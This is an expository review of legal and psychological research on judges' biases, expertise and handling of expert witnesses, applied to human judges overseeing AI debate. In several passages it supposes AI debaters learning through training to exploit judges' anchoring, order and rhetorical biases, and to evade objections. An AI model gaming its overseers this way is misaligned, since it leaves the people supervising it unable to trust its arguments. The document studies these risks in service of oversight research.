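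The wording of the rule probably matters too. Engel cites an experiment by Girvan in which legal education reduced the influence of stereotypes, but only when people had learned simple rules rather than standards that called for judgment. A developer may therefore get more from giving debate judges specific criteria than from hiring people with law degrees and telling them to be fair. Telling people to be fair seems to do little by itself, since the members of the public in Kahan and colleagues' experiment also had to imagine they were judges.

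### Anchors, frames and outcomes

In *The "Hidden Judiciary"*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) studied several kinds of error other than political bias among administrative law judges, who work for government agencies and decide disputes about matters such as benefits, licenses and building codes. They gave questionnaires to 39 of these judges at one conference and 103 at another. Administrative law judges usually specialize in one subject, and they face more review and get more feedback on their decisions than ordinary trial judges. The researchers thought this might make them more careful.

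One case tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. A manager had insulted a secretary for being Mexican and then fired her, and judges had to set damages for her distress. Every judge read that the secretary had mentioned a similar case on television, in which the claimant won damages. Half of them also read the amount, $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the amount and $50,000 with it. The share of judges who awarded nothing fell from 29% to 8%.

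The researchers also told half the judges that someone would very likely review the award, and asked them to explain it in writing. Neither the awards nor the effect of the anchor changed significantly. This suggests that making debate judges give reasons may not protect them from extreme numbers.

Another case tested framing, the tendency to react differently to the same facts depending on how they are presented. Some judges read about a landlord who charged $2,000 in rent and added $50 for paying by credit card. Others read about one who charged $2,100 and took off $50 for paying by check or cash. Eight of 17 thought the surcharge unfair, but only one of 21 objected to the discount. The researchers treat the two offers as equivalent, but the tenant offered the discount actually pays $50 more by either method. This makes the judges' more favorable view of the discount even more surprising.

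A third case was about a security guard who had seized a Black teenager in a toy store on suspicion of shoplifting. The judges had to decide whether the store had discriminated against him. When the boy had no stolen goods on him, 14 of 22 judges found discrimination, compared with 5 of 17 when he had some. Guthrie and colleagues interpret this difference as a mixture of hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. They concede that the stolen goods could also reasonably affect whether a judge believes the boy. A debate judge estimating what happened in the store should use that information.

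The judges' answers are harder to excuse in a case about a public employee who said her agency had fired her for being Muslim. The judges ranked four statements by how likely they were. One was that the agency had discriminated against her, another was that it had actively recruited a diverse workforce, and a third was that it had done both. A combination can't be more likely than either of its parts, but 84 of 99 judges ranked this one as at least as likely as one of its parts. If debate judges make the same mistake, a debater can make a claim more convincing by adding plausible details, even though each detail makes the claim less likely to be true.

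Guthrie and colleagues conclude that specialists decide much as generalist trial judges do, but the comparison is thin. They tested it statistically only on three short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The ball costs five cents.) The administrative judges averaged 1.33 correct answers and a group of Florida trial judges averaged 1.23, a difference that could easily be chance. For anchoring, framing and hindsight, they rely on their earlier experiments with generalists, which used different cases and found that hindsight swayed judges in only some of them.

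The results also provide little evidence about subject knowledge, because the cases seldom matched the judges' specialties. Only two of the judges at the conference where the rent case was used normally heard housing disputes. No laypeople decided the legal cases, so the experiment shows that these judges have the biases, but not whether their biases are as strong as other people's.

Reasoning ability, as the puzzles measure it, gave judges a slight advantage at best. Of the 18 judges who solved all three puzzles, 13 still ranked the combination too high, compared with 60 of the other 70. A developer who used a test like this to pick debate judges would probably still face most of the same errors.

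The lack of any visible benefit from feedback is less informative about AI debate, because administrative judges mostly learn whether their agency agreed with them, and agencies usually do. In one North Carolina study that Guthrie and colleagues cite, agencies adopted 82% of recommended decisions in full. Unlike almost all court judges, a debate judge who practices on questions with known answers can find out after each debate whether the verdict was right.

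Teichman, Zamir and Ritov (2023), in *Biases in legal decision-making*, compared professionals directly with laypeople and found that an irrelevant anchor influenced laypeople and law students but not prosecutors and defense lawyers. This seems to contradict the result for the secretary's damages. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, also mention experiments in which random numbers affected the sentences that judges and prosecutors chose. Perhaps professionals resist an anchor only when they have a firm idea of the normal range. That could explain the damages result, since there is hardly a normal range for a secretary's distress, but not the effect on sentences. It therefore seems safest to assume that resistance to one anchor is weak evidence of resistance to another.

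Two other biases in Teichman and colleagues' study, outcome bias and anti-inference bias, affected all groups about equally. Anti-inference bias is a reluctance to decide on evidence that requires an inference, even when it is as strong as direct evidence. It resembles the reluctance to rely on the share of buses a company runs. A debate judge with this bias would undervalue many good technical arguments, since most reach their conclusions indirectly.

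Prosecutors were also more willing than the others to call behavior negligent and to accept facts that supported a conviction. That could reflect a lower threshold, a different reading of the evidence, or the kind of person who becomes a prosecutor. This tendency would matter in a debate where one side accuses an AI system of sabotage and the other defends it. A developer could check the probabilities that former prosecutors give against known answers and correct for any lean, which is easier than removing a bias that depends on how a debater words an argument.

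### Intent and gruesome detail

Baez and colleagues' own experiment shows the clearest advantage for professionals on tasks other than reading statutes. It compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 members of the public without a law degree. The judges had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average and the lawyers for 13. Everyone read short stories in which one person harmed another, either on purpose or by accident. Half read gruesome descriptions of the injuries and half read plain ones. All participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how severe the harm was.

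Gruesome language made members of the public judge the acts as morally worse, but had no detectable effect on the judges or lawyers, who had presumably read many such descriptions at work. This is encouraging for AI debate, because vivid wording is one of the easiest things for a debater to learn. It is less clear whether the resistance would extend to unfamiliar kinds of vivid language, such as a frightening account of what an AI system might do after its release.

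Judges and lawyers also recommended less punishment than the public for accidents, and about the same for deliberate harm. Baez and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, but there is no correct score, out of nine, for how much punishment an accident in the stories deserves. The difference might equally reflect knowledge of the law, which treats intent as central to guilt.

Ratings of how severe the harm was come closer to having a right answer. The accidental and deliberate stories covered the same range of injuries, so someone who rated only the injury should have given both kinds the same score on average. Instead, all three groups rated deliberate harm as more severe. The gap was larger among the professionals, who rated deliberate harm about the same as the public did but accidental harm as less severe. On this measure, legal expertise seems to have made the bias worse, perhaps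 because years of judging intent make it harder to ignore intent when rating only the damage.

The professionals may also have differed from the public in other ways. The control group had mixed levels of education, so schooling in general could explain some of the professionals' resistance to gruesome language.

### Who speaks last

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), Wojciechowski, White and colleagues used a task that looks more like a debate. They divided each of six summaries from real Polish criminal files into a part that pointed to guilt and a part that pointed to innocence. The participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Some read the incriminating part first and others read it last, and then all rated the suspect's guilt.

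Whatever people read last had more influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the reading order moved the average rating by 0.21 for laypeople, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.073), and the researchers conclude that they have no evidence that professionals' biases are smaller.

That is accurate, but it doesn't show that the biases are equally large. The groups were small, and all three professional groups showed a smaller effect than the laypeople. Professionals most likely have the bias too, perhaps in a milder form. The effect sizes are rough estimates, because participants did the task at home over about two weeks and the legal professionals came from the first author's network.

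Some participants had to rate the suspect's guilt after the first part as well as at the end. Their final ratings moved further towards the second part than those of participants who rated guilt only at the end. This effect, too, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072).

Both effects matter for how to run an AI debate. If a developer randomly chooses who speaks last, the advantage of speaking last evens out over many debates. But both debaters will learn to save their most persuasive material for the end, whether or not it is their best evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges also reported probabilities after every round, which could have made them react more strongly to whatever came next. An experimenter could test this by having judges in half of the debates report a probability only at the end.

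Order can matter for good reasons in a real debate, because the last speaker has heard the other side and can answer it. In the Polish cases, neither part was a reply to the other, so changing the order should not have changed the rating. This makes the bias easier to identify in those cases than in a debate transcript. But Wojciechowski and colleagues report only how far the ratings moved, not which group came closer to the verdicts in the files.

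### When the judge departs from the rule

Calling these effects biases assumes that the researcher knows which details should matter. For court judges, the law usually determines that, but breaking a legal rule may not always be a mistake.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges the papers in an appeal from a war-crimes tribunal and just under an hour to decide it. They varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Engel reports that the defendant's personal characteristics strongly influenced the judges, though they were clearly irrelevant in law. The precedent had no detectable effect, although the judges' written reasons discussed it and did not mention the defendant's character. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to the language model GPT-4o, which followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant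 seemed.

The model did better by the standard of legal rules. But one could argue in the human judges' defense that a good judge notices when a rule gives an unjust result, and that sympathy sometimes helps them notice. The experiment can't settle this, because the appeal had no known right answer. Whether sympathy helps in judging an AI debate depends on the question. A judge deciding whether a drug works would be wrong to favor the more sympathetic patient, but when the debaters disagree about what a user ought to do, the user's circumstances may be the most important thing to know.

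Researchers can also think judges are departing from a rule when the judges are applying it. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found in other experiments that judges favored sympathetic people, including a man who needed marijuana for the pain of bone cancer over one with occasional mild seizures. Kahan and colleagues point out that the statute in that case required a "serious or debilitating" condition. Judges who favored the man with cancer were therefore reading the statute correctly, though they may also have felt sorry for him.

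Kahan and colleagues found that judges ignored who the parties were, while Spamann and Klöhn found that they did not. The results may differ because the two experiments tested for different kinds of bias. Kahan and colleagues' main estimate detects biases that push liberal and conservative judges in opposite directions. If both groups feel the same sympathy for a defendant, their decisions shift in the same direction and the estimate stays near zero.

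Shared biases are also harder to remove. Engel cites an experiment by Van Dijk, Sonnemans and colleagues in which panels made fewer errors than individuals, even when the experimenters simply counted votes. But voting doesn't help when every panel member makes the same mistake.

The judges' written reasons in the war-crimes case would also have misled a developer into thinking that the judges were debating precedent. To find out what sways a debate judge, a developer can more safely change a detail and see whether the verdict changes than ask the judge for an explanation.

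### Cases written by neutral researchers

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the case had no stake in the verdict. But researchers choose details they expect to mislead people, so the experiments probably make court judges look worse than they are in ordinary work. Rachlinski and Wistrich, who have run many of the experiments, think the field has focused too much on judges' failings.

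Most of these cases also had no one arguing the other side. In a debate, an opponent could tell the judge that the television award has nothing to do with the secretary, or that each added detail makes a claim less likely. People can resist some biases once someone points them out, so the effects might shrink. Vignettes can't show how much they would shrink when the opponent is a capable AI system.

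On the other hand, training could exploit a bias too small for these experiments to detect, such as the 5-point bias that Kahan and colleagues could not rule out. Suppose a debater tries two openings in 5,000 debates each and wins about half the time. The margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is then about 2 points, so a real difference of 5 points would be easy to detect. Training would favor the opening that won more often, even if nobody noticed why it worked. The debater could also combine that opening with an anchor, a gruesome example and a strong final turn, whereas most of the experiments tested one influence at a time.

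## Court records on experienced, specialised and trained judges

Unlike these experiments, court records show judges deciding real lawsuits, in which skilled lawyers argue both sides, a lot of money may depend on the result, and the judge can spend months on the case. Researchers can compare what happened to the decisions of judges with different backgrounds. But they cannot give two judges the same case, and they seldom know who should have won, so they have to rely on measures such as appeals.

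### A course in basic economics

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) covers disputes like the one between the bakeries and the flour mills. Its data are 714 American decisions from 1996 to 2006 that ruled on the substance of an antitrust claim. Federal trial judges wrote 641 of them. Administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote the other 73.

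To measure economic complexity, Baye and Wright searched each decision for 14 terms, including "regression", "economist", "expert report" and "game theory". They called a decision complex if it contained at least one, which gave 222 complex decisions and 492 simple ones. The measure is crude, since a judge might mention an economist only in passing, but an informal reading of the decisions suggested that it mostly worked.

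The study counted a judge as trained if, before the decision, the judge had attended a course in basic economics run by the Law and Economics Center at George Mason University. The course lasted about two and a half weeks and covered subjects such as how competitive markets work and how to value future income. The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Trained judges wrote 97 of the 714 decisions.

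Parties appealed 50% of the complex decisions and 26% of the simple ones. They appealed 23% of trained judges' decisions and 36% of untrained judges' decisions. Much of the gap between trained and untrained judges comes from the FTC, where parties appealed 92% of decisions and none of the judges had taken the course. Without the FTC decisions, Baye and Wright's figures imply an appeal rate of about 28% for untrained judges, which shrinks the gap from 13 percentage points to about 5.

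Baye and Wright then adjusted for the year, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the region. The table shows the estimated change in the appeal rate, in percentage points.

| Comparison | All decisions | Trial judges only |
|---|---|---|
| Complex case instead of simple | +10.7 | +9.6 |
| Trained judge instead of untrained, simple cases | −10.8 | −9.5 |
| Trained judge instead of untrained, complex cases | +8.8 | +8.0 |

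The effect of complexity is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the effect of training in simple cases is significant only at the 10% level. Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics helps judges with simple cases but doesn't prepare them for the testimony in complex ones. That seems plausible for such a short course, but the evidence on complex cases is weak. A rough 95% interval for the effect of training in those cases runs from 15 points fewer appeals to 32 points more, so the data don't show whether training had any effect there, and it could have helped as much as in simple cases.

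Experience with antitrust made almost no difference to appeal rates. Baye and Wright counted how many antitrust opinions each judge had already written, and found that each additional one lowered the rate by at most a fraction of a percentage point, which could be chance. However, many of the judges had written few or none, so the data include little of the experience that judges on a specialised court would gain.

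### Patent judges

Patent law is a better place to look for the effects of experience, because some American judges hear many patent cases and most hear few. In *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (2011), Kesan and Ball examined about 15,000 patent cases filed from 1995 to 2003. Half of the judges had seven or fewer of these cases, while four judges had more than a hundred each. Kesan and Ball looked at how long cases lasted and how often the higher court reversed the rulings that parties appealed. They did not use appeal rates, because filing an appeal is often strategic.

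Judges with more patent experience finished cases sooner. The median case lasted nine or ten months, and a judge who had handled 21 patent cases in the previous three years took about a month less than a judge who had handled one. The higher court also reversed experienced judges less often. For a typical appealed ruling on patent infringement, Kesan and Ball estimated a 26% chance of at least partial reversal if the judge had handled 11 patent cases in total, and 19% if the judge had handled 60. Patent experience had no clear effect on complete reversals, and years on the bench had no effect on either measure. Kesan and Ball call the argument for a specialised patent trial court "real but modest".

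The results are less clear for claim construction, in which a judge decides what the words defining an invention mean. Schwartz (2008) found no evidence that judges improve at it with experience. He considered three explanations: the task may have no determinate answer, judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it, or the higher court's decisions may give poor guidance. Kesan and Ball did find fewer reversals among judges who had handled more patent cases in the previous three years, but a judge's total number of patent cases made no clear difference.

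In 2011 Congress began a ten-year experiment in specialisation, in which judges in 14 trial courts could volunteer to take more patent cases. Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, analysed 434 appealed rulings from the first five years and found that the higher court reversed the volunteers no less often than other judges. This result is imprecise too. If the higher court completely reversed 15% of other judges' rulings, Semet's estimates would be compatible with a rate of about 6% to 28% for the volunteers. The number of patent cases a judge had handled also made no clear difference, and judges with more years on the bench did slightly worse on appeal.

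Experience as a visiting appeals judge did go with fewer reversals in patent cases. Nearly all American patent appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which sometimes invites trial judges to sit as visitors. Semet found that the court was 11 percentage points less likely to reverse former visitors completely and 15 points less likely to reverse them in part. The visitors may have learned to analyse patents better, or may only have learned what this court likes. The court may also go easier on former colleagues, or invite judges it already agrees with.

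Semet acknowledges that the method treats the Federal Circuit's decisions as correct, though they may not be. Miller and Curry, in *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts*, studied the same court's rulings on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. They found that ideology had more influence on judges with prior expertise, but that experience gained on the court did not have this effect. Agreement between this court and a trial judge may therefore partly reflect a shared opinion about how strong patents should be.

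### Equal errors, unequal appeals

Baye and Wright defend appeals as a measure because each side in an antitrust case has usually hired economists who can tell it whether the judge misunderstood the economics. An appeal is expensive, so a party that pays for one presumably thinks it can show a mistake. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't account for how the higher court will treat the judge.

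Suppose two groups of judges each decide 1,000 cases and get 200 wrong. The amounts at stake are spread evenly between zero and $2 million, and an appeal costs $200,000. The losers know whether the judge was right and appeal whenever the stake times the chance of success is more than the cost. The second group has a reputation for understanding economics, so the higher court is half as likely to overturn its decisions.

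| | No special reputation | Reputation for economics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of reversal if the decision was wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of reversal if the decision was right | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 150 | 100 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 160 | 0 |
| Appeal rate | 31% | 10% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 26% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions left after appeals | 160 | 180 |

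The judges with the reputation make exactly as many mistakes as the others, but they face a third as many appeals, and the higher court reverses them less often when someone does appeal. More of their mistakes therefore go uncorrected. A researcher with only the appeal and reversal figures would conclude that they are more accurate.

No one has shown that this explains Baye and Wright's result, but reversal rates cannot rule it out. The higher court reversed trained judges in about 14% of appeals and untrained judges in 24%, the same pattern as in the example. The 14% is also based on only 3 reversals in 22 appeals.

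### Which disputes reach a judge

The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes that reach judgment are unrepresentative of disputes in general. Suppose the bakeries are suing the mills for $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $150,000. If both sides think the bakeries have a 90% chance of winning, a trial is worth $750,000 on average to the bakeries and would cost the mills $1,050,000 on average. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. Both sides will prefer a trial only if the bakeries rate their own chances more than 30 percentage points higher than the mills do. Two well-advised sides will rarely disagree that much when the evidence is lopsided, so judges decide a disproportionate number of close cases.

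This selection can give a better judge a higher error rate. Suppose an untrained judge gets 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard cases wrong, while a trained judge gets 1% and 30% wrong. The parties can predict how the trained judge will decide an easy case, so they settle most of them. If the untrained judge decides 200 easy cases and 100 hard ones, while the trained judge decides only 20 easy cases and 100 hard ones, the untrained judge gets about 17% of decisions wrong and the trained judge about 25%.

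Something like this may have happened in the patent experiment. Semet suspects that specialised judges are good at encouraging settlements, in which case some of their best work never reached the higher court. Only about 8% of the roughly 25,000 patent cases in Semet's data led to an appeal that the parties did not drop or settle. Litigants could also influence which judge they got, and in the Eastern District of Texas they could practically choose one by filing in a particular division.

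### Judges who choose to be trained

Judges also chose whether to take the economics course. Those who gave up more than two weeks for it may already have been more curious or better at economics. Baye and Wright checked for one such difference, that the course attracted conservative judges whose decisions are appealed less often for reasons other than the training. Judges appointed by Republicans were only slightly more likely to have attended, and taking the appointing party into account did not change the results.

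In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, Wright (2008) responded to the worry that the trained judges were simply more curious. He argued that more curious judges should also have done better in complex cases, and the trained judges did not. But the estimate for complex cases is too imprecise to support this argument. Wright suggested that comparing the same judges before and after the course would be a better test, but said he did not have enough data. Only 31 decisions in the final sample came from judges who took the course later.

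Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) made that comparison with far more decisions in *Ideas Have Consequences*, though they asked a different question. The same centre's course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. It usually had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so when a judge attended depended partly on luck. The researchers compared how judges' decisions changed after the course with how their colleagues' decisions changed. They excluded judges who never attended, because those judges were already deciding differently and changing at a different rate. This weakens Baye and Wright's comparison, in which most decisions by untrained judges came from those who never took the course.

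After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They ruled against labour and environmental regulators more often and became more likely to send offenders to prison, although the course did not emphasise criminal law. In an earlier version of the paper, Ash and colleagues also reported that trained judges favoured weaker enforcement of antitrust law.

These changes could be improvements, since a judge who learns what a regulation costs may have good reasons to rule against it more often. But the course changed which way judges tended to rule, and that could itself reduce appeals, whether or not their decisions were better. If trained judges decided for defendants more often, and higher courts had the same tendency, losing plaintiffs would have less reason to appeal. Wright reported no sign that training affected how often defendants won, which counts against this explanation,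 though the sample of trained judges was small.

### Adding up weak evidence

If judges who know a subject finish sooner and face fewer appeals and reversals, the simplest explanation may be that they understand their cases better. The three measures could support this explanation together even if each is imperfect, but the support is weaker if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that subject knowledge makes judges more accurate, and each measure is twice as likely to favor knowledgeable judges if it does. If the measures are independent, three favorable results raise the probability to 89%. If the judges' reputation produces all three results, they count as one result and raise it only to 67%.

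Court records are closer to the second case. Appeals and reversals both depend on what the higher court does, and in the example of the two groups, its deference lowered both. Case length depends less on the higher court, but a judge can be quick and wrong. In *The Innovation Consequences of Judicial Efficiency*, Kim used a measure from outside the courts and found that companies in areas covered by the patent experiment increased their patent-based innovation by 6% to 7%. But companies may like fast or predictable courts even if those courts are inaccurate, and part of the increase came from companies patenting what they had previously kept secret.

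The results are also mixed. Semet and Schwartz found no clear benefit from specialisation or patent experience, and Baye and Wright found none from antitrust experience. Years on the bench did not reduce reversals in either Kesan and Ball's data or Semet's. Together, the studies give modest reason to think that subject knowledge helps judges and almost no reason to think that general seniority does.

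### Teaching debate judges the subject

Subject training is the most promising idea in these records for a developer choosing debate judges. It takes weeks instead of decades, and someone who knows what a regression does is better placed to notice when a debater misuses one. But the clearest benefit for court judges came in decisions that mentioned no economist, expert report or regression. AI debate is meant for questions at least as hard as the flour case, which Baye and Wright would have classified as complex because of its two economists.

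Even in simple cases, the benefit was a drop in appeals, which shows that the losing parties were more willing to accept the result. A debate judge doesn't have to satisfy the losing debater or a higher court. A course that only taught debate judges to explain their verdicts more convincingly could make the developer less likely to notice a mistake.

The course also had teachers who knew at least as much economics as the witnesses the judges would later hear. A developer can hire such teachers for subjects in which people still know at least as much as AI systems. When the debaters know more than any person, human teachers can cover only the part of the subject that people understand, and the debate may depend on the rest. General training in scientific method might transfer better to such debates, but these records contain no test of it.

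A course may also give debate judges a new bias. Ash and colleagues describe a view common among early law-and-economics scholars, that the threat of new competitors keeps even dominant companies in check. A judge who learned this as a rule of thumb might accept it in a market that no competitor can enter, and debaters would learn during training that the argument wins. The debaters would probably also pick up the course's vocabulary, because it makes an argument sound competent.

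A developer can avoid most of the problems with court records by randomly assigning half of a group of debate judges to the course, then scoring every judge's verdicts on the same debates with known answers. Some debates should cover questions where the course's usual reasoning leads to the wrong answer, to show whether the course has created a new bias.

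## Studies of how courts assess expert witnesses

Expert testimony is the part of a trial closest to an AI debate, because the adjudicator usually knows much less than the witness. A court judge can take a course in economics, but not in every subject that experts testify about. How adjudicators assess experts is also easier to study than most of what judges do. Researchers can plant a flaw in an expert's study and see who notices, so they know the right answer to at least one question.

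### Choosing between two experts

In 1901 Learned Hand, who later became one of America's most admired judges, pointed out that a jury needs experts because it cannot judge the matter itself, yet has to judge between them when they contradict each other. Courts had once put people with relevant experience on the jury or asked skilled advisers for an opinion, and Hand thought the later practice of each side calling its own expert witnesses was an anomaly. He wanted neutral experts to advise the jury, but in AI debate this remedy has the same problem as the neutral AI magistrate.

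The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that judges and jurors who don't understand a science fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanor. He thought that verdicts reached this way are often arbitrary, even when they happen to be right, and that people in court deserve better reasons. A developer doesn't owe an AI debater reasons for its loss, but a judge's reliance on demeanor still matters in AI debates because debaters will learn to act confident if judges reward it.

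Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful that a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five could help the jury in the flour case. In an AI debate, the two experts are often copies of one model, in which case most of this evidence applies equally to both.

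### When both experts are the same model

A judge cannot use credentials to choose between two copies of the same model, since both have passed the same tests. Interests can help a juror choose between human experts. Goldman cites a study of articles about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A juror who learns that only one of two economists earns a living by testifying for defendants has a reason to prefer the other. But both debaters get the same reward for winning, so a debate judge has the same reason to distrust each of them.

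The agreement of other experts is worth less than it seems, even among people. Suppose the jury starts at even odds on H, the claim that the mills overcharged. When an economist, X, asserts H, the odds on H rise by the factor

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false)

If a second economist, Y, agrees, the odds rise by a further factor

P(Y agrees | X asserts H and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H and H is false)

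If each economist is right 80% of the time, the first factor is 4, and the probability of H rises to 80%. If Y worked independently, the second factor is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X says, the second factor is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman points out that Y still adds nothing even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is as likely to accept X's mistakes as X's correct claims.

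Fifty copies of a model are close to fifty followers of the same leader. Asking them all evens out random slips, but a mistake that comes from their training will probably appear in most of the answers. And when the developer assigns the debaters' answers, their positions don't show what the model believes. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. The principle might fail for people because a follower may have had good reasons for choosing a particular leader, but a copy has made no such choice.

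A model from another company would be more independent, though probably not fully, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that only someone with expertise in a field can tell how much its experts depend on each other, and when they should. The same seems true of AI models, so a debate judge could not easily tell how much weight to give a second model's agreement.

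That leaves arguments and track records. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check it and esoteric if not. A juror can check whether an economist's table adds up, but perhaps not whether the regression behind it includes the right variables. Since expert arguments are full of esoteric statements, Goldman suggests judging them indirectly, by how well each expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

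This reasoning must change when the debaters are two copies of a model, because they know the same amount. If one keeps answering objections while the other runs out of replies, the most likely explanation is that the first has the easier side to defend. That supports its answer only if true answers are usually easier to defend than false ones. This is the central claim of debate, and a judge who goes by performance relies on it without checking it.

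Levy objects that debating performance is a bad guide to expertise even in humans. Well-prepared debaters can outperform experts who lack their rhetorical skill, and he thinks disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies. Having two copies of the same AI debate each other helps, because neither is more polished, but not if both are so polished that the judge can't tell whether an objection has been answered or evaded.

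Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of which expert to trust. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognize the expertise of an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right. When two copies of the same AI model debate, they share a track record, so it cannot help the judge decide which one to believe. A developer can still record how often the side using a given type of argument was right. If the side that relied on a single regression was right in only 45% of past debates with known answers, the judge has a reason to be cautious when a debater does so again.

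Such a record covers only questions that someone could eventually check. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. Similarly, a model that does well on questions with known answers may do worse, or behave differently, on questions nobody can check.

### What a judge has to check under Daubert

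Saks (2023) notes that lawyers have long feared that lay fact-finders give experts too much weight. American judges therefore screen experts before the jury hears them. From 1923, many courts asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. That standard came from a murder case in which the defendant, James Frye, wanted to use a blood pressure test, an ancestor of the polygraph, to show that he was telling the truth.

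In *Daubert*, two boys with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. Their eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier data on mothers and children. The company's expert replied that no published study had found a statistically significant link to birth defects. The lower courts excluded the boys' evidence because scientists didn't generally accept the methods behind it. In 1993, the Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance could no longer be the only test, and told trial judges to assess for themselves whether the science was reliable.

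The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone can test the theory and potentially prove it false, whether other scientists have reviewed the work for publication, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether scientists generally accept it. Koehler (2018) also lists whether the method has standards and controls. The Court said these factors were not a "definitive checklist". The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) explains that the Court used "reliability" to mean what scientists call validity. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including that of economists.

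The test is now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under its current wording, from 2023, the side offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the fact-finder, it rests on enough facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. In the flour case, the court judge would decide whether each economist's calculation was sound enough for the jury to hear, not which economist was right about the 12%, and the jury might then hear both.

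Koehler calls the Court's guidance sensible but vague, and asks how a trial judge is supposed to know whether an error rate is comfortably low. In *Up to the courts*, Skene (2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert at such a hearing for his method's error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A developer who treats a debater's win rate as a measure of its accuracy makes the same mistake.

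### Do judges notice a flawed study?

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state court judges, chosen to represent the whole country, about the *Daubert* criteria and what they mean. Of these judges, 91% approved of their role as gatekeepers, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), a dissertation that reviews much of this research, reports that 81% of the judges understood general acceptance and 71% understood peer review, but only 6% understood falsifiability and 4% understood error rates.

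The judges did best on the two criteria that let them defer to other scientists and worst on the two that require them to think about the science. They might do better in a real case, where lawyers would explain the terms in writing and the judge would have time to read about them. But federal judges didn't seem to use these two criteria in real cases either. In a 1998 survey that Austin describes, they said they had excluded experts mostly because the testimony was irrelevant or the witness unqualified. They cited falsifiability or error rates in fewer than 2% of cases.

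*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested more directly whether judges can recognize bad research. Florida judges were given a case about sexual harassment at work, in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects the way men treat women in the workplace. The experiment varied whether the study was sound or had one of three flaws, and whether it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

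All three flaws could occur in the flour case. A study has no control group if it looks only at the accused mills and not at flour prices in a region without a conspiracy. It has a confound if something else that could explain the result, such as the price of wheat, changed at the same time. And it risks experimenter bias if the economist who decides which invoices to count knows which answer the client wants.

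Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the psychologist's testimony, and neither flaws in the study nor its publication in a journal made a difference. Of the judges who rejected a flawed study, only 8% to 13%, depending on the flaw, mentioned the flaw as a reason. Because so few judges would have admitted any version of the testimony, a small effect on their decisions would have been hard to detect. Their ratings are probably more informative. Judges with some scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and rated the study with a confound lower.

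This is one of the more encouraging findings about court judges for a developer of AI debate, because the trained judges were better at recognizing both good and bad research, not just harsher overall. However, training made no difference to how judges rated the study without a control group or the one with possible experimenter bias. As with the economics course, the judges who had training may have been better at the subject even without it.

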